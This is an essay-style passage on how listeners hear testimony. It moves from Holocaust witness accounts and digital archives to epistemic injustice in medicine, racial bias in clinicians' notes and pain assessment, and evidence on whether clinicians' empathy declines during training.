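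Many months later, Laub wrote, historians at a conference watched the recording and objected that only one chimney had been destroyed. They said this error made the rest of the woman's account unreliable, and that Holocaust deniers would use any mistake to discredit everything. One of them added that she had given importance to a revolt that "historically, made no difference". Laub replied that the number of chimneys mattered less than the fact that a revolt had happened. People in Auschwitz could not imagine Jews staging an armed revolt there, he argued, and the woman was testifying to the moment when it happened. He also thought that giving testimony was an act of resistance.

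Laub believed that a listener's knowledge could interfere with a survivor's testimony. He had guessed from the woman's account that she had worked in "Canada", the prisoners' name for the warehouses where they sorted the belongings of people the SS had murdered. He asked about the name, and when it meant nothing to her he dropped the subject. He feared that pressing her with his own knowledge would stop her from telling him what she knew.

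Thomas Trezise, a literary scholar at Princeton, went back to the recordings and published his findings in *Between history and psychoanalysis* (2008), then developed them in a book, *Witnessing Witnessing* (2014). In the book, he argues that the witness Laub presented as one person is a composite of at least three women, and that Laub exaggerated or largely invented some of her features. The Fortunoff Video Archive's citation database links Laub's published reply to recordings of Irene W., Rose A. and Serena N., and the archive's entry for Trezise's book lists the same three. Trezise also points out that the screams, battle cries and stampede of prisoners in the essay's most vivid passage came from Laub. The few sentences Laub quoted from the witness mention only the explosion, the flames and people running.

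Trezise also disputes the historians' criticism of the witness. According to Laub, one historian complained that the woman had no idea what was going on, since the rebels had died alone and the Polish resistance had betrayed them. But Trezise found that she had said the men knew they would probably die, that the SS killed every one of them, and that help from outside might have come but did not. Her mistake about the chimneys was a common kind of error that historians routinely deal with, for example by comparing witnesses and checking other evidence. Trezise suspects that Laub's historians, who speak in a single anonymous voice, are partly a straw man. He agrees with Laub in rejecting the claim that the revolt made no difference, and asks whose history the historians had in mind.

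In *On Holocaust Testimony and Its "Reception" within Its Own Frame*, Laub (2009) defended his method, arguing that a researcher's personal investment in a testimony can produce important data if he carefully monitors his own emotional reactions, as psychoanalysts do with their reactions to patients. He also wanted interpreters to attend to how a witness struggles with an extreme experience as her story unfolds. Both practices could plausibly help a listener notice things that a transcript leaves out. But a listener's reactions are primarily evidence about him, and they can't establish whether the testimony came from one woman or three.

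The historians in Laub's essay thought a listener should learn from testimony what happened. Laub thought a listener could also learn what an event had meant to the person who lived through it. Trezise thinks a listener can learn both, provided he keeps track of what he has added himself and pays attention to other listeners. Judging by the recordings, Trezise has the better case. Laub remembered his witness much as she remembered the uprising, exaggerating the drama and getting the count wrong. He may still be right that a mistaken witness can convey something true, but his own example is weak support for that claim.

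The Italian oral historian Alessandro Portelli gives a better example. Police killed Luigi Trastulli, a young steelworker, in the town of Terni in 1949, during a protest against Italy's joining NATO. When Portelli interviewed people in the town decades later, many of them placed the death in 1953, during street fighting over mass layoffs at the steelworks. Contemporary records gave the correct date, and without them he could not have recognized the mistake or asked why so many people shared it. He concluded that a death in a brief scuffle over a treaty had come to seem too small, and that people had moved it into the struggle that mattered most to them. From their mistake he learned how much the layoffs had hurt.

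### Being moved without taking over

The historian Dominick LaCapra thinks people who study atrocity should let testimony disturb them. He recommends "empathic unsettlement", which Karpf explains as being receptive to other people's traumatic experiences without appropriating them. The listener imagines being in the survivor's position while remembering that it is not her own. LaCapra accuses Claude Lanzmann, who directed the documentary *Shoah* (1985), of over-identifying with the victims. Lanzmann said it pained him most that they had died alone, and that in a sense his film brought them back and killed them a second time, with him beside them.

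Keeping feeling out of the work can also distort it, by limiting what a historian studies. Otto Dov Kulka was deported to Theresienstadt and then to Auschwitz when he was ten, and later became a historian. He wrote an article about the part of Auschwitz where he had lived, using German documents and referring to the prisoners, including himself, in the third person. In a memoir many years later, he admitted that in all his research he had avoided the killing, humiliation and torture, because he could not otherwise have borne the work.

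A listener with the attitude LaCapra advises can still believe something false. Anne Karpf, a British writer and the daughter of survivors, describes how this happened to her when she interviewed Binjamin Wilkomirski for *The Guardian* in 1998 about *Fragments*, his acclaimed memoir of surviving the camps as a small child. He told her that he did not know his age, but also mentioned a birthday, 22 January. When she rang to ask about it, he said it was the date he had left Birkenau, and she wrote her article so that the two statements fitted together. She was also struck by how often he cried, because the survivors she had grown up among hardly ever did. Her mother, who had been a prisoner in Birkenau, said that no child so young had survived Majdanek, one of the camps in his story, but Karpf dismissed this too.

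Wilkomirski's memoir was a fabrication. Karpf thinks she could not bring herself to dispute his testimony because her parents' had been so central to her life. Although she knew intimately how survivors talk, he passed as one with her, much as Collins's colour-blind speakers passed as people with normal vision. Two others saw through him: Langer, who said he had taken the book for fiction from his first reading, and Karpf's mother, who knew a plain fact about a camp. Karpf believed him because she respected survivors, which is the opposite of the error in which prejudice makes listeners doubt truthful speakers.

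### Reading a whole archive by computer

One person watching 50,000 two-hour interviews for eight hours every day would need about 34 years. Todd Presner of the University of California, Los Angeles, told The Holocaust History Podcast that no single listener can take in all these testimonies, even though each needs to be heard individually. In his book *Ethics of the Algorithm* (2024), he argues that computers can help to preserve and analyse them, according to *How digital humanities can enhance understanding of Holocaust testimonies* (Jacobo, 2024).

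The Shoah Foundation's index affects what a researcher hears. *Listening After the End: The Ethics of Algorithmic Memory*, a review in CEU Review of Books, sets out Presner's view that how people segment testimony and tag it with standard keywords shapes which memories survive. Anything the indexers had no keyword for becomes hard to find. Presner and his colleagues Anna Bonazzi and Lizhou Fan therefore tried other ways of indexing testimony. One method uses short sequences of words. Another extracts "semantic triplets" of subject, verb and object, so that "I hid the bread" becomes I, hid, bread. Researchers can then search for what people did, including small acts of defiance that an index of places and topics would miss.

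The researchers tried these methods on what Levi called the "grey zone", the compromised position of prisoners whom the SS drew into running the camps. This is a demanding test because understanding what these prisoners did depends on knowing who forced whom. If a program shortens "they made me beat him" to "I, beat, him", it removes the coercion that explains the act. The researchers have to record that coercion and check the results against the full interview.

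Greenspan could compare what Rubin told him with what she had told the soldiers in 1945. A study in Presner's book used machine learning to group 89,759 questions that interviewers had asked. A collection this large lets researchers look for habits that no single interviewer would notice, such as raising certain subjects regularly with women but seldom with men.

All these methods begin from text, and a transcript of Adek Stein's interview would not include his anxious look around the room. The Fortunoff archive decided early on not to make transcripts, partly on principle and partly because of the cost, which Naron puts at about $3 million for the whole collection. Presner's book analyses recorded voices as well as words, according to its publisher, Princeton University Press. A program can measure how long a silence lasts, but it is much harder to tell whether the witness is grieving, tired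 or trying to remember a name, and a human listener may get that wrong too.

Presner is wary of reducing people to what he calls "bare data". His example is the identity-card system that Jacobus Lentz devised in the occupied Netherlands, whose precise categories helped the Germans deport more than 100,000 Jews. He prefers projects such as Let Them Speak, an online archive where readers can search survivors' accounts and trace a passage back to the interview. If hundreds of survivors describe the same thing, such as the thirst on the trains, many of those who died probably felt it too. These shared accounts fill a little of the gap that Levi described, but they don't cover what only the dead went through.

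USC Dornsife's *Todd Presner presents on new book about digital humanities and Holocaust memory* reports that Presner uses the term "distant witness" for the field's situation as the last survivors die. One response is the Shoah Foundation's Dimensions in Testimony, in which a visitor asks a question aloud and software picks the closest match from answers a survivor recorded. The visitor can ask anything, but the survivor on the screen will not interrupt to correct her if she confuses Belzec with Belsen.

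## When patients' accounts are not believed

Karpf accepted a false memoir because she respected survivors. Patients more often complain of the opposite error, in which a listener gives too little weight to a true account. A doctor who often makes that error could hear thousands of accounts of illness and still learn little about what being ill is like.

### Fricker's two injustices

The philosopher Miranda Fricker named two forms of the problem in her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). One, testimonial injustice, happens when a listener gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about who she is. Fricker's main examples involve race and gender. *Medical misogyny*, an article on women's healthcare in the UK, points out that someone who assumes a person is unreliable may never ask for her view.

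Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts to make sense of an experience because the people who have that experience have had little part in shaping the society's shared concepts. For example, before anyone had the idea of sexual harassment, a woman who suffered it at work struggled to explain what was wrong, even to herself. Her harasser lacked the concept too, but this suited him because nobody could challenge what he did. This kind of injustice can happen even when no individual listener is prejudiced.

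In *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* (2017), the philosophers Ian James Kidd and Havi Carel argue that people with chronic illnesses are especially vulnerable to testimonial injustice, where prejudice leads others to doubt their word, and hermeneutical injustice, where they lack shared concepts for making sense of their experience. They accept that dementia or psychosis can make someone much less reliable, but they object to doctors who judge a patient's credibility by a stereotype of ill people instead of by how reliable that patient is.

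Kidd and Carel's version of hermeneutical injustice differs from the harassment example because they think ill people usually do have words for what they go through, but medicine makes little use of them. If a patient says that her body no longer feels like her own, her doctor may class the remark as "subjective" and do nothing about it. Kidd and Carel also accept that some experiences, such as extreme pain, are very hard to describe to anyone who has not had them. An impatient doctor therefore adds to a difficulty that the patient would have with any listener.

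### How an account loses weight

Suppose a woman tells her doctor that period pain keeps her in bed for three days every month. Her account can be discounted at several points before anyone treats her.

The doctor may start from a stereotype. Kidd and Carel describe ill speakers whom others see as too anxious to think straight, or as "the moaner" or "the drama queen". A doctor who thinks this way hears "I can't get out of bed" as "it's rather sore". If the patient is calm and precise, the doctor may decide that this is one of her good days. Haste gives the stereotype more influence, because a doctor who cuts an account short has to fill in the rest from what he already believes. Kidd and Carel cite a 1984 study of 74 office visits in which doctors first interrupted after 18 seconds on average, and only 17 patients finished their opening statement. Prejudice against particular patients can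 hardly explain a habit that affected three quarters of them.

He then orders an ultrasound scan, which looks normal. A scan can show a cyst but not pain, and it often misses endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. If he concludes from the scan that she cannot be in much pain, he has used a test for certain causes to measure how much she hurts. Kidd and Carel connect such mistakes with medicine's preference for numbers and "objective" findings. They borrow the philosopher Christopher Hookway's term "informational prejudice" for refusing to accept that some kind of information could be relevant. Doctors ask patients about symptoms and side effects, but seldom about what it is like to live with them.

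A clinician who doubts a patient's account may write in her record that she "insists" the pain is severe. Other clinicians can tell from the word that he was not convinced, but not why. He might also call her a "poor historian", shorthand for a patient who gives an unreliable or incomplete account. Several doctors have suggested that the poor historian is sometimes the clinician who failed to get the story.

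The next doctor may read this before meeting her. Ishani Ganguli, a primary care physician at Harvard Medical School, says that clinicians copy passages from each other's notes, so negative remarks can influence readers who do not share the first writer's bias. A third doctor could then find two notes that doubt the woman and take them for independent opinions. A language model trained on the notes could make the same mistake. The woman may read the notes too, because US healthcare providers have had to give patients free access to their electronic records since April 2021, according to Hopkins Medicine's *Physicians More Likely to Doubt Black Patients* (2021).

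By now she may be frustrated and tearful. Kidd and Carel describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people whom nobody believes become so tense that they actually give worse accounts. Her doctor would then have evidence for a stereotype, partly because he did not believe her.

### Doubt in medical records

Beach, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice*, read 600 notes from an American internal medicine clinic and found three signs of disbelief: quotation marks around a patient's words (had a "reaction" to the medication), verbs such as "claims" and "insists", and sentences that present symptoms as hearsay. They then used software to search for these signs in 9,251 notes by 165 physicians about 3,374 patients. Notes about Black patients had 48% higher odds of containing a quotation and 25% higher odds of containing a doubting word than notes about White patients,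 and they presented more of what the patient said as hearsay.

In a much larger study, *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) analysed just over 13 million notes that 12,027 clinicians in one health system wrote between 2016 and 2023. They trained a language-processing program to distinguish phrases that suggest doubt, such as "he insists he has stopped drinking", from similar phrases that do not, such as "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist". Only 0.82% of notes contained language that undermined a patient's credibility. The odds of a note containing such language were 29% higher for Black than for White patients, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, insurance, use of an interpreter, substance use disorder, severe mental illness, hospital department and type of clinician. The odds were 50% higher for phrases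 that questioned a patient's competence, such as "poor historian", and 16% higher for phrases that questioned honesty.

The absolute difference is small, with about four more notes in every thousand undermining a Black patient's credibility before adjustment. Beach and colleagues call the words they counted the tip of an iceberg, because clinicians can also convey doubt more subtly. That is plausible, but their count cannot show how much subtle doubt there is. Phrases about drug-seeking, however, were less common in notes about Black patients, and the researchers suspect that clinicians avoid them because they know the stereotype. If so, clinicians may still suspect drug-seeking but have learned not to write it down.

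The counts of doubting words are weaker evidence about women, and do little to show that clinicians doubt them more than men. In the 2021 study, notes about women differed from notes about men only in their quotation marks, with 22% higher odds of containing at least one. The larger study left quotation marks out because clinicians often use them without meaning to express doubt, and it treated gender only as a factor to adjust for. Women do report being disbelieved, as in a 2020 UK government report on endometriosis care, where they described how hard it was to get professionals to take their pain seriously.

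Clinicians can also trust patients while paying them little attention. Asian patients had 15% lower odds than White patients of having their credibility undermined, and 30% higher odds of praise such as "good historian". Yet *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, an analysis of 1.8 million critical care notes, found that physicians attended less to the negative experiences of Black and Asian patients than to those of White patients. Beach and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have shallower conversations with patients they see as foreign, and so have fewer chances to doubt them, which would not help the clinicians understand those patients' suffering.

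None of these studies could check whether the patients were telling the truth, and some of the doubts were presumably justified. The comparison by race shows bias only if Black and White patients in similar circumstances are equally reliable, which seems a safe assumption. Beach and colleagues stress that their results describe a population and do not show that any individual clinician who wrote "insists" was biased.

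### Race and the disbelief of pain

Studies of pain bear more directly on whether clinicians believe what patients say they feel. In a study of emergency care, Todd and colleagues found that 57% of Black patients with broken limbs received painkillers, compared with 74% of White patients, although the two groups reported similar pain. Staton and colleagues compared patients' ratings of their own pain with physicians' estimates and found that physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients.

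Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, looked for beliefs that might explain this. They gave 222 white medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) fifteen statements about biological differences between Black and White people, eleven of them false. The participants also read two invented cases, about a Black patient and a White patient, rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment.

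About half of the medical trainees in the study rated at least one of the eleven false statements about race as "possibly true" or higher. People often cite this as showing that half of trainees hold false beliefs about race, which is a stronger claim. The average participant endorsed 11.55% of the statements, or a little over one. It is still startling that a quarter of the residents and 40% of first-year students thought it at least possible that Black people have thicker skin. The lower figure among residents may not be due to training, because there were only 28 of them and the researchers did not follow the same students over time.

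Participants who endorsed more of the false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's, and their treatment recommendations for him were less accurate. Those who endorsed few rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and showed no bias in treatment. The study therefore found no general tendency among these trainees to rate a Black patient's pain lower. It measured how much pain they imagined a patient to be in, which is slightly different from whether they would believe a patient who reported being in pain.

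Racial hostility does not seem to be the main cause of racial bias in judging or treating pain. Hoffman and colleagues report that in earlier research, people's racial attitudes, whether stated or measured indirectly, mostly failed to predict this bias. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) reports that Black and White Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain. The paper's last two experiments traced this assumption to ideas about status and hardship more than to race itself. People apparently assume that hardship toughens people, so those who have suffered most may find it hardest to convince others that they are suffering now.

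### Whether it counts as testimonial injustice

In Fricker's definition, the loss of credibility must come from prejudice about the speaker's identity. *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* (Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen, 2025) argues that many of the best-known medical examples do not clearly meet this definition. It starts with a scene Carel saw in a hospital, where a doctor was stitching a woman who had just given birth. She said that it "really, really hurts", and nobody responded. She called out again and asked whether he was using an anaesthetic, and he said there was no need because he had nearly finished.

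Carel and Kidd took the scene as a sign that the staff had not registered the woman's pain or had not thought it worth a response. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the doctor may have believed her completely. If he had one stitch left, an injection would have meant at least two more painful pricks. He should have explained this, but failing to explain is not prejudice. In another published case, psychiatric staff mistook a young man's true claim to be related to the Soviet leader for a delusion. Nielsen and colleagues think this may have been an innocent error.

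The Cardiff University blog post *Testimonial injustice in healthcare* (2023) makes a similar point about a patient whose doctor refuses painkillers while stitching a cut wrist. The patient wanted the doctor to acknowledge the pain as well as believe in it, so the remedy may be better communication. A philosopher objected that clinicians often despise people who cut themselves, so prejudice was quite likely. The post's author replied that she had meant an accidental cut. One missing word had changed the most likely explanation, which shows how little a short description can settle.

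Nielsen and colleagues also complain that researchers have no agreed test for testimonial injustice. Some cases rest on a bystander's impression and others on a patient's complaint, without anyone asking the doctor. Later papers cite earlier ones as proof that the problem is common, although the original authors had admitted that they lacked the data. Nielsen's team goes too far in saying that it could find no empirical study of the problem's extent, because Beach's team had published a count of doubting language in medical records in 2021. But that count supports Fricker's original claim about race better than it supports Kidd and Carel's claim about illness. Everyone in the records was a patient, so comparing Black patients with White patients cannot show whether doctors believe people less because they are ill.

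In *A reply to “Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare”* (August 2026), Byrne, Carel and four colleagues concede that there are few systematic studies, that talk of victims and perpetrators is unhelpful, and that researchers have neglected the clinician's side. They deny that a doctor's conscious medical reason rules out prejudice. The doctor with the needle might sincerely think that he was sparing the woman an injection and also assume, without noticing, that women exaggerate after childbirth. This is possible, but it could be said of any doctor, so it cannot show that this one was prejudiced.

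Byrne and colleagues make a stronger case with research on stigma. In one questionnaire, clinicians report whether they would attribute a physical symptom such as chest pain to mental illness if the patient had a psychiatric diagnosis. If many said they would, that would show at least a risk of testimonial injustice towards people with a particular kind of illness, which the comparisons by race cannot show. Byrne and colleagues also cite a large Norwegian survey in which patients who reported more epistemic injustice were lonelier and more depressed. Being ignored may well make people lonely, but lonely or depressed people may also be quicker to feel ignored. The survey also has the fault that Nielsen and colleagues identified, because only patients answered it.

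### Doubting a feeling and doubting a cause

Some of what patients say deserves more trust than the rest. Kidd and Carel say that patients have great authority on the lived experience of illness, and that doctors often understand other aspects of it better. So a doctor needs a much stronger reason to doubt that a patient is in pain than to doubt her theory of the cause. Medical records use doubting words about both kinds of claim, and about others. "Claiming that Tylenol does not work for her" expresses doubt about a patient's account of her own pain, while "He adamantly denied smoking" expresses doubt about behaviour that a patient might have reason to hide and that has little to do with his suffering.

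A doctor quoted by Carel and Kidd complained that patients say irrelevant things like "when I eat lettuce my elbow hurts". A patient who says this describes a pain, when it comes and a possible cause. Nielsen and colleagues think a doctor can safely ignore the remark. Byrne and colleagues reply that leafy vegetables are high in nickel and can set off joint pain in people with a systemic nickel allergy. The condition mostly affects women, and Byrne and colleagues blame sexism in medicine for some of the ignorance about it, though their evidence comes mainly from other conditions such as endometriosis. Doctors don't have to investigate every sore elbow because of one unusual allergy, but a doctor who rejects lettuce as the cause still has no grounds for doubting the pain. The patient is also probably the only person who could have noticed when it came.

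Believing what a patient reports feeling does not guarantee good care either. A clinician who puts chest pain down to anxiety may fully believe that the patient's chest hurts and still miss a heart attack.

The two kinds of doubt are hardest to separate in contested illnesses such as ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome). People with ME/CFS have disabling fatigue that gets worse after exertion, and no test can confirm the illness. A patient may say that she is exhausted, that a short walk puts her in bed for two days, and that the cause is physical. A doctor who suspects a psychological cause is not denying the exhaustion or the two days in bed, but the patient may well hear him as saying that she isn't really ill. Byrne, in earlier work on the condition, proposed that some apparent testimonial injustices are better explained by medicine's lack of adequate concepts.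 On that view, a doctor could believe everything a patient says about how she feels and still be unable to explain it satisfactorily.

Patients who expect disbelief may change what they say. According to Byrne and colleagues, some people with chronic pain take great care to appear credible, and some withhold information. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this kind of self-censorship "testimonial smothering". Agi Rubin stopped talking about Birkenau for a similar reason. A doctor whose patients edit themselves hears tidier and calmer accounts than a friend would, and may conclude that the illness is easier to live with than it is.

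## What years of exposure do to clinicians' empathy

Doctors may underestimate illness because patients edit what they say and because the work has changed the doctors. Many people who teach medicine believe that daily contact with suffering wears empathy away, starting in medical school. The evidence for this is weaker than its reputation suggests. Most of it comes from students' ratings of their own empathy, and nearly all the large studies stop after a few years, long before the end of a career like Meyerend's.

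### Burnout, compassion fatigue, vicarious trauma and emotion regulation

The psychologist Herbert Freudenberger brought the word burnout into research in 1974, after watching volunteers at a free clinic in New York become exhausted and cynical. Most researchers now measure it with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson published in 1981. *The association between empathy and burnout in medical students* (Cairns, Isham and Zachariae, 2024) lists burnout's three parts as emotional exhaustion, depersonalisation (cynicism and detachment from patients) and a reduced sense of personal accomplishment. The usual explanation is that a job keeps demanding more than a person has the time, energy or support to give. Those demands need not involve anyone's suffering, so a software engineer can burn out too.

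Carla Joinson used the phrase compassion fatigue in a nursing magazine in 1992, writing about nurses worn down by hospital emergencies. Charles Figley, a psychologist who studied trauma, adopted it in 1995 as a kinder name for secondary traumatic stress, in which people who help trauma survivors develop symptoms like the survivors' own, such as nightmares. Figley thought empathy itself caused the harm, because helpers who empathize with a patient's fear expose themselves to it, and after enough exposure they have less empathy to give. The usual measure is the Professional Quality of Life scale, which Beth Hudnall Stamm developed from Figley's earlier test. It measures compassion fatigue as burnout plus secondary traumatic stress, with no separate score for lost compassion.

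Lisa McCann and Laurie Anne Pearlman introduced the term "vicarious traumatization" in 1990 for a slower change in what therapists believe. A therapist who has heard hundreds of accounts of child abuse may stop trusting babysitters, or feel unsafe in her own home. Pearlman's Trauma and Attachment Belief Scale measures such beliefs, including those about safety, trust and control, but not whether they are wrong. A therapist may therefore score high because she has learned that abuse is more common than she thought, although a high score is supposed to show that the work has distorted her view of the world.

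Emotion regulation is what people do to change or hide a feeling, and it isn't necessarily a sign of harm. The psychologist James Gross distinguishes reappraisal, thinking about a situation differently, from suppression, keeping a feeling from showing. He and Oliver John published a ten-item questionnaire about both in 2003. A nurse can look calm beside a dying man with gurgling breath for different reasons. She may feel less alarmed because she knows the sound comes from mucus, which is reappraisal. She may be as alarmed as the family but keep her face still, which is suppression. Or she may be burned out and feel very little.

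### The case for a decline

The best-known evidence comes from *The devil is in the third year* (Hojat, Vergare and colleagues, 2009). The researchers gave the Jefferson Scale of Physician Empathy to 456 students at Jefferson Medical College on orientation day and at the end of each of the four years. Students rated their agreement with twenty statements about caring for patients on a scale from 1 to 7. Scores did not change significantly in the first two years. They fell at the end of the third, when the course shifts towards looking after patients, and had not recovered by graduation.

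Only 121 of the students identified themselves on all five occasions. Because the same people answered each time, their decline in empathy cannot be due to empathic students dropping out of the study. The other 335 showed a similar pattern, as did men and women, and students in different specialties.

Neumann, Edelhäuser and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy Decline and Its Reasons*, reviewed 18 studies from before 2010. Nine of the eleven studies of medical students and all seven studies of residents found a significant decline in empathy, and none of the 18 found an overall rise. Neumann and colleagues suggest that trainees who face serious illness and death feel vulnerable, identify too closely with patients, and then protect themselves by treating patients as less than human.

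Exposure to suffering is only one of the causes in their review. Studies that measured distress, such as depression or burnout, linked it to lower self-rated empathy, and researchers traced the distress to humiliation by senior doctors, long hours, lack of sleep and too little support from family and friends. Some also blamed short hospital stays, which give students little time to get to know their patients. Exhaustion and mistreatment might therefore lower a student's empathy even if none of her patients were very ill.

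### How large the decline is

Colliver, Conlee and colleagues (2010) re-examined eleven studies in *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated*, converting the total scores into the average rating per statement. Ratings fell by about 0.2 of a point between the first and last years of training, on scales of five, seven or nine points. The largest fall was 0.5, and ratings rose by 0.1 in one study.

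Such changes look bigger when they are reported as total scores. The Jefferson scale has twenty statements, so an average fall of 0.2 per statement lowers the total by four points. A student who had marked 6 for every statement would lose four points by marking 5 on four of them.

Colliver and colleagues also found that response rates fell by an average of 26 percentage points over training in the studies that reported them by year. The true decline in empathy could be larger than measured if the missing students were burned out, or smaller if they were empathic people who saw no need to answer the same questions again. This problem doesn't affect the results for Hojat's 121 students, who answered all five questionnaires, though people willing to identify themselves each time may not be typical.

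More recent surveys have mostly confirmed that any decline is small. In a survey of more than 10,000 students at American osteopathic medical schools, discussed in MDedge's *Letters from Maine* column, students in the clinical years scored lower on empathy. The difference was statistically significant but "negligible"; with that many students, even a trivial difference can pass a significance test. At Leicester in England, *Does empathy decline in the clinical phase of medical education?* (Keshtkar, Ward and colleagues, 2024) found a drop of 1.82 points on the Jefferson scale, or less than a tenth of a point per statement.

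A small average change could still hide large changes in individuals. *Empathy and Its Predictive Factors in Undergraduate Health Professional Students* reports no overall change in empathy in a group of nursing and other health students, but almost half gained empathy and almost half lost it. Some of this is probably noise. People rarely answer a questionnaire the same way twice, so some would appear to gain and others to lose even if nobody had changed.

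Andersen, Johansen and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 newer studies from 20 countries in *Revisiting the trajectory of medical students' empathy*. Fourteen found lower empathy in later years of training, and the other sixteen found higher, unchanged or mixed levels. Most of the studies compared different students at different stages of training, so they cannot show that anyone changed. Only two of the six studies that followed students over time found lower empathy in later years. Andersen and colleagues conclude that nobody can say in general that empathy declines with training.

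### How the result depends on the measure

Researchers disagree about what the Jefferson scale measures. Andersen and colleagues say it measures affective empathy, while Cairns and colleagues classify it as cognitive. Carrard, Bourquin and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectories of medical students' empathy nowadays*, say it measures students' attitudes towards empathic relationships with patients. Colliver and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.4 between the Jefferson scale and another empathy questionnaire, so scores on one account for only about a sixth of the variation in the other.

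Changing the scale can reverse the finding. In a 2017 study by Smith, Norman and Decety, 122 American students' scores fell on the Jefferson scale but rose on the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy. The students also became better at recognising other people's emotions. Carrard and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found significant change only in studies using the Jefferson scale. That could be partly because fewer studies use the other scales, which makes small changes on them harder to detect.

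Students' behavior can also differ from their self-reports. In a study by Chen and colleagues, which Andersen and colleagues reviewed, third-year students rated their empathy lower than second-years did but showed more of it when observed in a clinical examination. In Ethiopia, final-year students reported about as much emotional empathy as first-years and did better at naming emotions from photographs of people's eyes. *An exploration of changes in cognitive and emotional empathy among medical students* (Youssef, Nunes and colleagues, 2014) reports that students in later years at a Caribbean medical school rated themselves lower on two questionnaires, but that the ratings had little relation to scores on the same eyes test. *Cognitive and behavioural empathy* (Junod Perron, 2025) reports that fourth- and sixth-year students in Switzerland rated themselves alike but behaved differently, mainly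 in what they said.

Students' ratings of their own empathy could fall while the students improve. A third-year student who has just failed to comfort a frightened patient has learned how hard it is, and may give herself a lower rating. Colliver and colleagues suggest that trainees may mistake feeling unprepared for a loss of empathy.

The 2025 study by Carrard and colleagues is one of the better tests because it measured how well students recognised emotions as well as how they rated their own empathy. The researchers invited medical students at the University of Lausanne to take part in four rounds between 2021 and 2023, and analysed 3,224 questionnaires from 1,667 of them. Scores on the Jefferson scale rose until the fourth year and then levelled off. On the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy, scores for both kinds of empathy rose between the second and third years and then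 levelled off. The students also watched 42 clips of actors who spoke nonsense sentences while expressing one of fourteen emotions. The number of emotions they identified kept rising until the fifth year.

All these gains were small. Students completed fewer than two questionnaires each on average, so the results partly compare different people. Lausanne also teaches communication throughout the course, and the Spanish school studied in *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training* (Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues, 2025) had added workshops, so the results may not apply to schools that teach less communication.

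The clips are also a narrow test. An actor pretending to be disgusted is much easier to read than a patient hiding her fear, and a student can name an emotion correctly without judging how strong it is. But none of the Lausanne measures fell, and at least one probably would have if medical school generally destroyed empathy.

### Whether burnout lowers empathy

Cairns and colleagues combined 21 studies of 27,129 medical students and found that students with more empathy tended to have less burnout. The correlation was weak (−0.15), with differences in burnout accounting for only about 2% of the variation in empathy. Some negative correlation was almost inevitable because the burnout inventory includes detachment from patients as a symptom. The clearest link was between cognitive empathy and a sense of accomplishment (0.21). Affective empathy had no significant link with any part of burnout,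 which fits poorly with Figley's idea that feeling with patients wears people out.

Most of the evidence linking burnout and empathy comes from surveying students only once, so it cannot show which came first. The Lausanne researchers therefore followed 1,852 students from 2021 to 2024 for *Empathy, mental health, and burnout during medical school* (2026). Being more burned out than usual one year did not predict being less empathic than usual the next, nor did low empathy predict later burnout. Because the measurements were a year apart, however, the study could have missed shorter effects, such as a bad month on the wards that temporarily dulled a student's empathy.

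Unlike Cairns's team, the Lausanne researchers found that students with more affective empathy also had more burnout at the same point in time. Strong affective empathy may therefore burden some students, though there is no sign that it wears them down over time.

### Doctors watching needles

Jean Decety, who worked on the study of 122 American students, had earlier studied the effects of experience on doctors' brains. In 2007 he, Yawei Cheng and colleagues scanned fourteen physicians who practised acupuncture and fourteen people who did not while they watched needles going into a mouth, hand or foot, and a cotton bud touching the same places. In the comparison group, the needles activated regions that also respond when people are in pain themselves, including the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. The physicians did not show this response, but they had more activity in prefrontal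 regions associated with controlling emotion and in the temporoparietal junction, which is active when people think about what others believe or feel.

Decety, Yang and Cheng used scalp electrodes in 2010 to find out how early the difference arises. People without medical training responded differently to the needle and the cotton bud within about a tenth of a second, but physicians showed no such early difference. Neumann and colleagues cite this finding to support their account of why empathy declines. Decety's team interpreted it more favourably, suggesting that physicians feel less alarm and so have more attention free for helping. This would probably help a doctor who has to find a vein in a screaming child's arm.

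That is plausible, but neither experiment tested whether the physicians were better at helping. Comparing groups also can't show that practice caused the difference, since people who recoil from needles may avoid such work. Acupuncturists also know from experience that their needles hurt very little, so their weak response may reflect an accurate judgment about needles. Their responses to someone else's burn or broken leg would be more informative.

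### Distress and compassion

The neuroscientists Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki argue that sharing someone's pain can lead to two states. In empathic distress, the observer is upset on her own account and wants to get away. In compassion, she feels warmth and concern for the other person and wants to help. The Danish hospice nurses who hid in "technical busyness" seem to have been escaping empathic distress. Singer and Klimecki think this distress causes compassion fatigue, which they would rename "empathic distress fatigue".

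They and their colleagues tested the distinction in a 2014 experiment. Volunteers first practised sharing the feelings of people who were suffering, and afterwards videos of people in distress made them feel worse than before. They then practised compassion, which reversed the effect and raised their positive feelings. The two kinds of practice also changed activity in different brain regions. The experiment supports the claim that the two states differ more strongly than the claim that compassion protects a nurse over a thirty-year career, because the training was short and the volunteers did not have to treat anyone in the videos.

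### How much is due to the job

Sinclair and colleagues reviewed the healthcare research on compassion fatigue in 2017 and concluded that the term was poorly defined. Researchers had rarely explained what compassion was before claiming that it ran out, and the term had become a euphemism for many kinds of stress at work. Later research supports this criticism. Cairns and colleagues planned to include compassion fatigue in their review but found too few studies, and they list the Professional Quality of Life scale among the measures of burnout.

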